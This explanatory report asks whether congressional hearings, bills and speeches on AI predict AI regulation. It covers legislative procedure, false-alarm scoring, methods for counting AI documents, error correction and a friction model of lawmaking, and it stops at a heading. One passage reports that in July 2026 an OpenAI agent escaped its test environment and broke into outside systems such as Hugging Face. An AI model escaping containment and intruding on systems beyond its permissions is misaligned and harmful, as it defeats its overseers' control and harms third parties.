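# Measuring legislative attention to AI as a leading indicator of regulation

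## What legislative attention is and what a leading indicator must do

Legislative attention is the share or amount of a legislature's recorded activity that concerns a given subject. Researchers measure it by counting committee hearings and bills on the subject, and mentions of it in floor speeches. A leading indicator is a measure that moves before some outcome, often enough and with few enough false alarms to improve forecasts of that outcome. Economists have long looked for leading indicators of recessions and currency crises. If attention to artificial intelligence (AI) were a leading indicator of AI regulation, a tally of hearings and bills in Washington would give an early, if rough, idea of the laws to come.

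Legislative attention to AI has certainly risen. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 5 witnesses at AI hearings in Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The value of these counts as a leading indicator depends on how closely hearings are tied to lawmaking, and the connection is fairly loose.

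### From bill to law

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a federal bill, but they need nobody else's agreement to do so. In the House, the sponsor files the text electronically or drops it into a box called the hopper, and the bill gets the next available number. On July 23, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it became H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors, members who signed on from the start.

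The Speaker of the House then refers the bill to the committee or committees that deal with its subject. Many bills go no further. A committee receives far more bills than it can consider in a two-year Congress, and its chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses the few that it will consider.

The chair may hold a hearing, at which invited witnesses speak and take questions. A bill can advance without a hearing, and a committee can hold a hearing when no bill exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes legislative hearings from oversight hearings on how agencies carry out policy, investigative hearings into alleged wrongdoing, and Senate confirmation hearings for the President's nominees. For counting, it is more useful to separate legislative hearings, which deal with a specific bill, from nonlegislative hearings, in which a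 committee investigates a problem or oversees an agency with no bill before it. The Research Service's legislative category is slightly wider because it includes hearings that help a committee shape a bill nobody has introduced yet. The committee has no duty to do anything more after a legislative hearing.

If the chair does want to move the bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect that vote to succeed, so a markup is much better evidence of intent than a hearing. But a bill that clears committee still has several steps to go before it becomes law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

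Majority party leaders largely decide what the House votes on. Most bills that reach the floor come up under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Most of the rest need only a simple majority and are debated on terms that the Rules Committee proposes. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where opponents can prolong debate until three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, vote to end it. Both chambers must agree to identical text. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Congress rarely achieves. Political scientists call the sum of these hurdles institutional friction.

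Nearly every step leaves a dated public trace, but the traces differ a great deal in price.

| Step | Who has to agree | What there is to count | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The sponsor alone | Bill, date, sponsor, cosponsors | Some drafting time |
| Hearing | The committee chair | Date, subject, witnesses | A slot in a crowded committee calendar |
| Markup | The chair, then a committee majority | Amendments, votes, often a written report | Committee time and a position on the record |
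| House floor | Majority leaders, then a majority or two-thirds | Debate and votes | Floor time and a position on the record |
| Senate floor | A majority, and often 60 senators first | Debate and votes | Often several days of floor time |
| Signature | The President | A public law number | Concessions to the President, usually made earlier |

The most plentiful traces of legislative attention also require the least commitment. A member can file a bill to please a constituency or to cite it in a campaign, without expecting it to advance. A hearing requires more commitment, because it takes a slot the chair could have given to another subject.

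Floor speeches are not part of this sequence, and scholars disagree about whether they signal real support. A common view is that they are cheap talk. *The Power of Economic Interests*, a paper on how organized interests shape what members of Congress discuss, argues that a speech is a real signal of support because it requires the member to give something up and informs the groups that hear it. That may well be right, but a speech signals only one member's support, and a law needs a House majority and, most of the time, sixty senators.

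### Why a forecaster would want the measure

The appeal of legislative attention as an indicator is mostly practical. The record is public, grows every week that Congress sits, and can begin years before there is a law. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Policy Agendas Project* describes a free database that sorts congressional hearings, new laws and executive orders by topic from 1947 on, so researchers can study how attention to older subjects changed before laws on them passed.

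Laws are too rare to watch in the same way. Congress.wiki's *Legislation of the 119th Congress* (2026), an unofficial tally, shows that members introduced 14,757 bills in the first 16 months of the Congress that began in January 2025, and the President signed 83, or about 0.6 percent. The Congress still had eight months to run. A figure like this is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in comparable cases, without regard to the evidence in the present case.

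The base rate has to match the question, though. The 0.6 percent applies to a randomly chosen bill. Whether Congress will regulate AI at all is a different question, because members have filed many bills on the subject and only one has to pass. The comparable cases are then other subjects, or other periods of about two years, and the base rate could be far higher.

### Four tests

To be a leading indicator, legislative attention has to change before regulation does. A rise in hearings can be the result of a law, because committees hold oversight hearings on laws that already exist. Hearings can also cluster in the last months before a bill passes, when party leaders have already said they intend to pass it. That rise comes before the law, but too late to be of much use.

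A leading indicator has to give few false alarms and few misses. A false alarm is high attention with no law in the set period. A miss is a law that no rise in attention preceded. Reducing one tends to increase the other. A forecaster who treats every hearing as a warning will miss almost no laws, but most of the warnings will be false alarms.

Economists who study currency crises have a method for tracking both errors. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, evaluated a warning system at the Federal Reserve by sorting each month, for each indicator, into one of four cells.

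| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator gives a signal | A: good signal | B: false alarm |
| Indicator gives no signal | C: miss | D: correct silence |

The share of pre-crisis months with a signal is A/(A+C), and the share of quiet months with a signal is B/(B+D). Economists call the second share divided by the first the noise-to-signal ratio, and a lower ratio is better. Its inverse is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as often a signal appears when the outcome follows as when it does not. A ratio of 1 means the signal does not help predict the outcome.

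Edison's results show why one score is not enough. The real exchange rate's deviation from its trend was the best indicator by noise-to-signal, but it ranked fifteenth by the share of crises that got at least one warning. It signaled month after month ahead of several crises and gave no warning before many others. Export growth ranked in the middle on noise-to-signal, yet it gave some warning of 72 percent of 89 crises. The system as a whole frequently missed crises or predicted ones that never came, and Edison recommended it only as a diagnostic aid alongside ordinary monitoring of a country's economy.

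When few periods end in a law, even a useful indicator can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 100 periods, 5 end in a law. Attention is high in 4 of those 5 and in 19 of the other 95, so the likelihood ratio is 80 percent over 20 percent, or 4. But only 4 of the 23 periods of high attention end in a law, so about five in six of the signals are false alarms. High attention is still informative, because it raises the probability of a law from 5 percent to about 17 percent.

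Finally, attention has to add something to what the forecaster already knows. This may be the hardest test to pass. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take over Congress in January 2027. If AI hearings double that year and a law follows, the change of party control might explain both, and forecasters will have known about that change since the November election. The hearings that prompted the prediction raise a related problem. In early December, members of both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China. A count of AI hearings could well include those sessions, even though they were a response to a scandal rather than a bill.

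News can play the same role as party control. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into outside systems, including the AI software platform Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on July 21 and that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on testing advanced models the same day. Obernolte's bill followed two days later. If incidents like this drive both the bills and any eventual law, a forecaster who already follows the news learns little from counting the bills. The incident can't fully explain this case, though, because Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft AI bill that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, already had out on June 4.

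### What counts as regulation

The tests mean little until the outcome is defined, and "regulation" can refer to at least five things: a statute that only mentions the technology, a statute that puts enforceable duties on those who build or use it, a statute that limits regulation by displacing state law (preemption), a federal agency rule, or a presidential executive order.

The jump in witnesses in 2023 came before nearly all of them. Stanford HAI lists most of what followed:

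- President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued late in 2023, set reporting requirements for advanced models. The Trump administration revoked it in early 2025.
- The Commerce Department wrote a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and some model weights (the trained parameters of an AI system), then rescinded it in May 2025.
- The Take It Down Act, which became law that same month, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, AI-generated ones included. Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours.
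- In July 2025 the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large spending bill, so preemption came close and failed.
- An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Congress also enacted its annual defense authorization act that December, and Tech Policy Press, in its *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expected the act to significantly affect how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. Someone who predicted in 2023 that rising attention would bring "AI regulation" could therefore claim to have been right several times, including about two executive orders that pushed in opposite directions. A count of hearings cannot distinguish between those directions, because a hearing on whether to restrain AI companies and a hearing on whether to restrain the states each add one to the total.

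The number of laws counted also depends on the choice of outcome. Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related federal laws between 2016 and 2025, and warns that volume doesn't measure significance. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists one enacted law, the Take It Down Act. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the tracker covers only selected topics, but a forecaster who doesn't specify which kind of law they mean could be off by a factor of 25.

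A binding statute is the most sensible outcome to use when testing whether attention in Congress predicts regulation. Executive orders need no hearing or vote, and the next president can revoke them. Statutes that only mention a technology are so common that one will follow almost any rise in attention.

### A rule for scoring past technologies

The internet, biotechnology and cryptocurrency all drew the attention of Congress before AI did, and one rule can test whether that attention predicted regulation. A peak in attention is a hit if a binding statute on the same technology follows within 24 months, and the time between the two is the lag. A peak with no such statute is a false alarm, and a binding statute with no peak in the 24 months before it is a miss. Peaks should be picked from the attention figures alone, because anyone who starts from the date of a famous law will find some rise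 in attention before it.

The 24-month window comes from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading indicators of currency crises* (1997), which treats an unusual value of an indicator as a warning that a crisis might occur within that time. Edison kept the same window but wrote that they had set it "somewhat arbitrarily" and that results depend heavily on such choices. There is a slightly better reason to use it for Congress, because a Congress lasts two years and a bill that has not become law by the end of it dies, so its sponsor has to start again.

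The length of the window is still a choice, and for AI it can decide whether a peak counts as a hit or a false alarm. Suppose the peak is 2023, which had 131 witnesses. The President signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, about 17 months after the end of 2023 and about 29 months after its start. The peak is a hit if the lag is counted from the end of the year, but a false alarm if it is counted from the start, in which case the Act itself might be recorded as a miss. A 36-month window would make the peak a hit either way. Longer windows generally turn some false alarms and misses into hits, even though attention has not become any more informative. With a ten-year window, some law would follow almost any peak in a busy field.

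The rule also leaves cell D of Edison's table empty. It counts hits, false alarms and misses, but not the periods with no signal and no law, which are also needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Counting them requires dividing each technology's history into periods.

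## How AI is counted in hearings, bills and floor speeches

To find a peak in attention to AI, researchers first have to decide which documents are about AI. They do this in several ways, and the results can differ a lot. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 27 federal AI laws up to 2024, but a year later Stanford HAI counted 25 up to 2025.

### From keyword lists to language models

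The simplest method is a keyword search, which returns every document in a collection that contains at least one term from a short list, such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The method takes little work, anyone can repeat it, and it works on a bill filed yesterday. *Open Political Corpora* (Smirnova, Shahid and Mayr, 2025) presents PoliCorp, a free website where users can search about a million speeches from the German parliament, going back to 1949, and download the matches.

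Precision is the share of documents selected by a keyword list that are about AI. Recall is the share of all documents about AI that the list selects. Adding "algorithm" to the list lowers precision by bringing in speeches about social media feeds, but leaving it out lowers recall by missing bills on automated hiring that never use the phrase "artificial intelligence".

Precision can be poor even when the search terms look sensible. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, looked for sentences about energy in hearings of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. They started with four words, used software to expand the list to 100 related words, and read 1,000 of the matching sentences. They judged 291 irrelevant, so the list's precision was about 71 percent. Some of the irrelevant sentences were only about procedure and happened to name a committee.

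In hand coding, trained people read each document or a summary of it and assign it to a topic from a written codebook. The Comparative Agendas Project (CAP), a research network that grew out of the Policy Agendas Project, sorts hearings, bills, laws and speeches from many countries into 21 major topics. Because the topics stay the same, a researcher can compare a hearing from 1955 with one from 2025. AI isn't one of the major topics. CAP has a technology topic, but a hearing on AI in hiring could go under labor and one on autonomous weapons under defense. CAP data are useful for studying the history of older subjects and measuring a legislature's total activity, but researchers still have to find the AI documents themselves.

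Human coders also disagree with each other. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) had three people assign about 400 speeches from the Croatian parliament to CAP topics. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the pairs of coders scored between 0.59 and 0.68. Researchers usually want 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum. An automatic method judged against labels like these can't appear much more accurate than the coders' agreement allows.

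A supervised classifier is a model trained on thousands of documents that people have labeled. It then gives every other document a label and usually a confidence score. *Politics of Feelings* (Aroyehun 2026) used one to sort 1.77 million speeches in Congress between 1973 and 2024 into CAP topics. On speeches held back for testing, its macro-F1 was 0.857. F1 combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, which is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all the topics, so a small topic counts as much as a large one. A classifier is limited by its training examples, and one trained on speeches about AI from 2018 would have very few examples about chatbots.

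Topic models need no labeled examples. The researcher supplies the documents and often the number of topics, and the model finds words that tend to occur together. It returns a list of words for each topic and an estimate of how much of each document belongs to it, and the researcher then interprets the topics. Topic models are good for exploring an unfamiliar collection but poor for tracking a subject over time, because adding a new year of speeches and rerunning the model can change all the topics, and a subject as small as AI was in 2017 may not get a topic of its own. They work better as a second check. To find AI spending in government contracts and grants, Stanford HAI first searched for AI terms, then used a topic model and a small language model to score each match for relevance. Staff read the matches that scored below 20 percent.

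The newest method is to give a large language model the codebook's instructions and have it label each text. The model needs no training examples, and it can quote the passage that justifies its label. Stanford HAI now counts national AI laws in the G20 countries this way. An AI agent searches legislative websites with keywords in the local language, and Google's Gemini classifies each text by whether it is legislation relevant to AI. In a second pass, Gemini records details of the relevant texts, such as sector, aims and legal status, and a last pass extracts supporting quotes. Staff check the final list. The quotes are probably the best part of the design, since they let a reader see why a law is on the list.

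### ParlaCAP: a language model trains a smaller one

ParlaCAP, a dataset built by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, gives a CAP topic to each of 8 million speeches from 28 national and regional parliaments in Europe, in more than 20 languages. The team drew 1,200 speeches from each of 29 collections and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label all 34,800, with an extra category for speeches that had no policy content. This cost about $100. Labeling all 8 million at the same rate would have cost roughly $23,000, so the team trained a much smaller model on GPT-4o's labels and used it to label the rest.

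To test the result, an expert labeled between 824 and 876 speeches in each of four languages by hand. The scores below are macro-F1.

| | English | Croatian | Serbian | Bosnian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| ParlaCAP's small model | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Best earlier classifier trained on human labels | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The small model did about as well as GPT-4o, and GPT-4o agreed with the three Croatian coders about as well as they agreed with each other (0.60 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha). The small model also beat classifiers trained on human labels. Those classifiers had mostly trained on other kinds of text, such as news and budgets, so the comparison is stronger evidence that training on the right documents helps than that machine labels are better than human ones.

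For the full dataset, the team labeled a speech "Mix" whenever the model's confidence was below 0.60. In the tests, this threshold set aside about one speech in ten and raised the English score to 0.76.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. Three of the four test languages are very closely related, so the accuracy in Hungarian or Turkish is unknown. The test sets also contain roughly equal numbers of speeches on each topic, unlike real debates. When a topic is rare, many more speeches on other topics could be mislabeled as belonging to it, so precision falls.

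Rare topics were a problem in training too. GPT-4o found only 145 speeches about public lands, and the small model's F1 on that topic was just 0.30. The team then searched English translations of the speeches for terms such as "national park" and "forest fire", had GPT-4o check the matches, and added the 779 it confirmed. The F1 rose to 0.80. Someone who wanted to add an AI label could do the same, using a broad keyword list to find candidates and a language model to remove false matches. ParlaCAP comes with an English translation of every speech, so one list would cover all 28 parliaments. But the training speeches mostly date from 2015 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, so an AI label would need newer examples.

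### CoCoHD: 27 years of hearings

For hearings in Congress, the closest equivalent is CoCoHD, a dataset that Hiray and colleagues collected from the Government Publishing Office's website. It covers 32,697 hearings of 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for all but 262 of them. A typical transcript runs to more than 30,000 words. Each entry also has the title, date, chamber, committee, members, witnesses and prepared statements, and the numbers of any bills that came up. The bill numbers let a researcher separate, at least roughly, legislative hearings from nonlegislative ones. The team also cleaned up the committee names, which the official records spell in several ways.

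CoCoHD has no AI label either, but researchers can search the full text of its transcripts. This works better for studying past technologies than for forecasting, because committees don't have to publish transcripts and can take months or even years when they do. The team found no transcripts from the Energy and Commerce Committee for 2021 and 2022, because the committee had put video first during the pandemic. A researcher who didn't know this could mistake the gap for a collapse in attention. A forecaster who wants this month's figure has to use titles and witness lists, which committees normally publish around the time of the hearing.

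### Choices that change the curve

Besides identifying which documents are about AI, researchers have to decide what counts as one unit of attention. Stanford HAI has changed this definition several times in its AI Index. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 editions with *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021).

| Edition | Record | What adds one to the count | How the search works |
|---|---|---|---|
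| 2021 | US Congressional Record | An event, such as a debate or the reading of a bill | Full phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" |
| 2021 | UK and Canadian debates | A single remark | Same |
| 2021 | Federal bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports | A document | Any of about a dozen AI keywords |
| 2025 | National laws in 114 countries | A law | "Artificial intelligence" in the text |
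| 2026 | National laws in the G20 | A law | Agent search, Gemini, then a staff check |
| 2026 | Hearings in Congress | A witness appearance | Keywords in the title or description, then a staff check that AI is the central focus |
| 2026 | US state laws | A law | "Artificial intelligence" in the final text, plus laws from an outside tracker |

The 2021 edition counted events for the US and mentions for the British House of Commons. A Senate debate in which ten senators brought up AI added one to the US count, while ten separate remarks in the Commons added ten to the British count. The two curves appeared a page apart but are not comparable. Counting events measures how widely AI comes up but misses debates getting longer or more intense. Counting mentions captures those changes, but a single enthusiastic member can raise the figure alone.

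The 2021 edition's count of documents has a different problem. The edition found that mentions of AI had more than tripled from one Congress to the next, to 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 reports by the Congressional Research Service. Half of the 486 documents therefore came from Congress's research staff. Those reports reflect what members want to know about, but they take members very little effort, so it's odd to count them together with bills.

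The 2026 edition counts witness appearances instead. Stanford HAI recorded 425 of them at 107 hearings, or about four per hearing. If a chair invites eight witnesses to a hearing instead of four, the count rises by four even though the committee has held no more hearings. For lawmaking, the number of hearings is probably the better measure.

The 2021 edition left out abbreviations, which avoided false matches. In older records "AI" can mean avian influenza or artificial insemination, and a careless search for the letters also finds "said" and "Taiwan". But people stop spelling out a term once it is familiar, so a search for the full phrase can miss more mentions just as attention is rising. Counting events reduces this problem, because an event counts if even one speaker uses the full phrase.

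Counts of legislative attention to AI differ in whether they search titles or full text, and in whether they include passing references. Stanford HAI's count of hearings uses titles and descriptions and requires AI to be the main subject, so it will miss a privacy hearing at which every witness talks about AI. The state count includes too much, because one mention of AI anywhere in a law's final text is enough. Among the state AI laws of 2024, Stanford HAI highlighted a Massachusetts act that put $1.26 billion into information technology, of which about $25 million, or 2 percent, was for AI. It also listed a New York act that makes social media companies disclose their terms of service. Each counts the same as Colorado's act on discrimination by high-risk AI systems, which puts real duties on companies.

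A keyword search can produce a very different total for AI spending from an agency's own figure. Stanford HAI reported that a keyword search of the Pentagon's research budget request for 2021 found $5 billion for AI. The Pentagon's own figure was $841 million.

According to a footnote in the 2026 edition, the state count includes only laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". But according to the appendix, Stanford HAI also took laws from a tracker run by MultiState, a government-relations firm, whether or not they used the phrase. This is a reasonable way to improve recall, but it makes part of the count depend on MultiState's judgment of what an AI law is.

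If members file more bills on everything, the number of AI bills will rise even if their interest in AI hasn't grown. Measuring AI's share of all activity solves this. The CoCoHD dataset has about 1,200 congressional hearings a year, and Stanford HAI found about 12 AI hearings a year between 2017 and 2025, so AI took up roughly 1 percent of hearings. This figure is rough because the two sources cover different periods.

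Shares can also mislead. A war or a pandemic can lower the AI share while the number of AI hearings stays the same. The share also depends on what is included in the total. Aroyehun removed purely procedural speech, such as motions to adjourn, and Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues left out everything said by the chair. Smirnova and colleagues kept speeches by the German parliament's presiding officer but put them in a separate category. A share is clearly better for judging how much Congress cares about AI compared with other subjects, but the raw number is still worth keeping because even a single bill can become law.

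The drop from 27 federal laws to 25 comes from the switch to Gemini. Russia's total fell from 20 to 5. A running total of enacted laws can't shrink unless someone changes what counts, so neither drop reflects what the legislature did. Stanford HAI warns that the numbers differ because the method changed. A forecaster should take a whole series from one edition and never combine editions.

### Correcting for errors

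All these methods make errors, and when a subject takes up only about 1 percent of the record, even a small error rate can distort the trend. But a researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them.

Two rates matter. The true-positive rate is another name for recall. The false-positive rate is the share of documents *not* about AI that the method selects by mistake. The observed share is then a mixture of AI documents that the method caught and other documents that it picked up by accident:

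observed share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a very good classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. It sorts 10,000 speeches in each of two years, and the share it labels as being about AI doubles from 1.5 to 3 percent.

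| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches selected | 150 | 300 |
| Selected by mistake | About 99 | About 98 |
| Selected and really about AI | About 51 | About 202 |
| Precision | 34% | 67% |
| True share of AI speeches | 0.56% | 2.25% |

The true share of speeches about AI rises fourfold, but the measured share rises less because the classifier produces about 100 false positives each year. Precision doubles even though the classifier hasn't changed, because there are more AI speeches to find. A precision figure from one year therefore can't be used for another.

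The correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If a researcher checks 1,000 speeches that aren't about AI and finds that the method wrongly selected 10, the estimated rate is 1 percent, but the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The true rise is 2.5-fold if the rate is 0.5 percent and sixfold if it is 1.2 percent. At 1.8 percent, the formula gives an impossible negative share for the first year. For a rare subject, the researcher therefore needs to check many thousands of irrelevant documents, or read everything the method selects and remove the mistakes.

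Recall matters less when it stays the same from year to year, because it cancels out when one year's share is divided by another's. But recall sometimes changes. If it fell to 0.60 in the second year, perhaps because members had switched to saying "AI", the true share that year would be 3.4 percent and the rise would be sixfold.

Stanford HAI's count of hearings is fairly reliable. Staff read every match, so it should include few false positives. The count surely misses some hearings, but if it misses about the same share every year, its growth rate is more trustworthy than its level.

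### Direction

Counts of laws, like counts of hearings, do not show whether legislators favor more or less regulation. In 2025 Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, while Montana passed a Right to Compute Act limiting the government's power to restrict computing.

To separate them, coders can ask four questions about each bill:

- Does it restrict AI, by putting enforceable duties or bans on those who build or use it?
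- Does it promote AI, for example by removing an obstacle?
- Does it fund AI?
- Does it preempt state law?

Asking separate yes-or-no questions about each bill works better than forcing it into a single category, because a bill can get more than one yes. Montana's act, for example, both promotes and restricts AI. Stanford HAI notes that it requires those who run critical infrastructure with AI to have a risk management policy that lets humans override the system.

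Coders also need to record which version of a bill they read. Texas lawmakers started with a broad AI bill and removed most of the duties on private companies before passing it in 2025. Someone who coded only the first version would have predicted a much stronger law than Texas got. A simple count could also record a 2025 Colorado act as one more AI law, even though it delayed the main deadlines in the state's existing AI law to mid-2026.

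Researchers usually code text for relevance first and then for direction. Hiray and colleagues did this with their 1,000 sentences on energy, having two people label each sentence independently and a third settle any disagreements. Of the 709 relevant sentences, 183 discouraged fossil fuels, 133 supported them, and 393, more than half, were neutral or mixed. The team then trained one classifier for each step, and the one for relevance did better. Because direction is harder for a model to judge, a score for direction in AI hearings will be noisier than a simple count.

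Language models may make this kind of coding cheap enough to do routinely. Stanford HAI already uses Gemini to record the aims of each law, including safety, transparency and the promotion of innovation, but its headline totals still combine laws with different aims. Reporting totals by aim would make the series far more useful for forecasting regulation.

### When machines write the record

All these methods depend on texts in the record taking someone some effort to write, which is becoming less true. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for machine-written passages in written statements to the UK Parliament and in motions in the Swedish one. To train a detector, they took 1,400 texts per country from before the chatbot era and had Gemini summarize each one. Gemini then wrote new texts from the summaries,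 except for half of the British ones, which OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote. The detector learned which words and pairs of words were typical of human and machine writing. On paragraphs that were not in its training data, it was right 95 percent of the time in English and 97 percent in Swedish.

The team then ran it on newer texts. The share of the British statements with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 2.35 percent in 2021 to 15.45 percent in the first four months of 2026. In Sweden, the share of motions flagged this way rose from 0.99 percent in the 2021–22 session to 9.43 percent in 2025–26. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI.

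The earliest figures come from before ChatGPT, so they are almost certainly all false positives, which the correction formula can remove. If the detector catches every machine-written text, the true shares are about 13 percent in Britain and 8.5 percent in Sweden, and they are higher if it misses some. This assumes that the false-positive rate hasn't changed since 2021, which may be wrong, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose could start to write like it.

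When the detector scored each text as a whole, it flagged far fewer: 2.1 percent of the British statements and 6.5 percent of the Swedish motions in the latest period. Especially in Britain, AI typically seems to have helped with a paragraph or two.

Counts of bills and speeches may be losing their value. Drafting time was one of the few things limiting how many bills members of Congress introduced. If members can draft a bill in an afternoon for every news story, there will be more periods with many AI bills and no law. These false alarms would move the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

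Members of Congress have never had much trouble getting bills drafted, because both chambers employ lawyers who write them free of charge. Easier drafting should also increase the number of bills on every subject, which would leave AI's share about the same.

The number of texts that Suvanto and colleagues collected gives a rough idea of whether volume has risen. British statements barely increased, from about 750 a year between 2014 and 2020 to about 790 a year since, even though the detector flagged more texts in Britain than in Sweden. But most British statements come from ministers, who probably always had enough people to write for them. Swedish motions are a closer match for American bills because a member can file one alone. Their average rose by about a third, from 4,300 per session to 5,700. The later average includes a session from before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't explain all of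 the rise and may not explain much of it.

Neither set of texts includes any American bills, so the effect on Congress is still mostly a guess. The argument for a weaker signal seems at least partly right for bill introductions. It applies much less to hearings, because a hearing takes up the same committee time no matter who wrote the chair's opening statement.

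## Theory and long-run data on how attention turns into law

A good count of hearings and bills helps a forecaster only if attention tends to turn into law, which can take a long time. Congress made major changes to Social Security, the federal pension program, in 1939, and calls to expand it began almost immediately. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) describes what followed. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform, advisory commissions supported it, and committees in both chambers held hearings and reported bills. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Yet over the next decade Congress enacted only two very minor adjustments. Then, in August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly increased the number of people in the program. Real spending, which had grown 3 percent the year before, grew 25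 percent in the next fiscal year and 37 percent in the year after that.

With a 24-month window, the 54 bills of 1941 count as a false alarm. A forecaster looking back from 1949 would have seen years of attention to Social Security and almost no law, and could reasonably have concluded that such attention had very little predictive value.

Policy barely changes for long periods, then changes suddenly and by a lot. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and Jones and colleagues attribute it to institutional friction.

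### The friction model

The model starts with an imaginary government that can act at no cost. S is the signal, or the information that reaches the government about a problem. R is the response, measured as a change in what the government does, and β is the benefit of acting on each unit of signal. Then:

R = βS

If the signal doubles, so does the response. Real governments also have to pay for agreement, for carrying out what they agree on, for finding information and for noticing the problem in the first place. In American lawmaking, reaching agreement costs far more than carrying it out. Subtracting the total cost, C, gives:

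R = βS − C

The government does nothing until the benefit of acting exceeds the cost. Below that point the formula gives a negative number, which means no response.

Suppose β is 1, C is 5, and the signal is 3, 4 and then 6 in three successive years.

| Year | Signal | Response without friction | Response with friction | Response with friction and a backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
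| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The signal rises every year, but no law passes until the third. The formula explains this delay, but not why the law is so big when it passes. With friction, the response in the third year is only 1, much smaller than it would be without friction.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) supplies the missing part with a comparison to earthquakes. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while pressure builds between them. When the plates finally slip, they release years of pressure at once. The last column of the table adds this in the simplest way. The signal still has to exceed the cost, but once it does, Congress responds to everything it has left unanswered, so the response is 3 + 4 + 6 − 5 = 8. This seems fairly realistic. Getting a small law through both chambers is often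 nearly as hard as getting a large one through, so people who have waited for years will try to put everything they want into the bill that passes.

In this model, a hearing is a response to the signal, not the signal itself, and it faces much less friction than a law. If the friction is 2 for a hearing and 5 for a law, one signal can produce both at different times. The table applies the formula, without the backlog, to three hypothetical signals.

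| | Signal in years 1, 2 and 3 | Hearings | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow climb | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Stalled climb | 3, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sudden shock | 1, 1, 6 | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 1 |

During a slow climb, hearings are an excellent leading indicator because they start two years before the law, even though they do not cause it. A stalled climb looks the same for the first two years, but no law follows, so the hearings are a false alarm. A sudden shock produces the hearings and the law together, so the hearings give hardly any warning. Something like this happened in early 2020, when Congress held dozens of hearings that mentioned the coronavirus within a few weeks and the President signed the first emergency funding law on March 6.

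Whether hearings predict laws therefore depends on how signals usually move, which the model doesn't specify, and on the cost, which changes and can't be observed. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that a war or an economic crisis makes it harder for other subjects to get attention, while concern about one problem can make it easier to act on a related one. A change of government can also matter if the old majority had ignored a problem because the people it affected voted for the other party. The same number of hearings could therefore be followed by a major law in one Congress but not in the next. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about earthquakes, noting that geologists know roughly how many small and large ones to expect but can't predict a particular one.

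### Measuring friction with kurtosis

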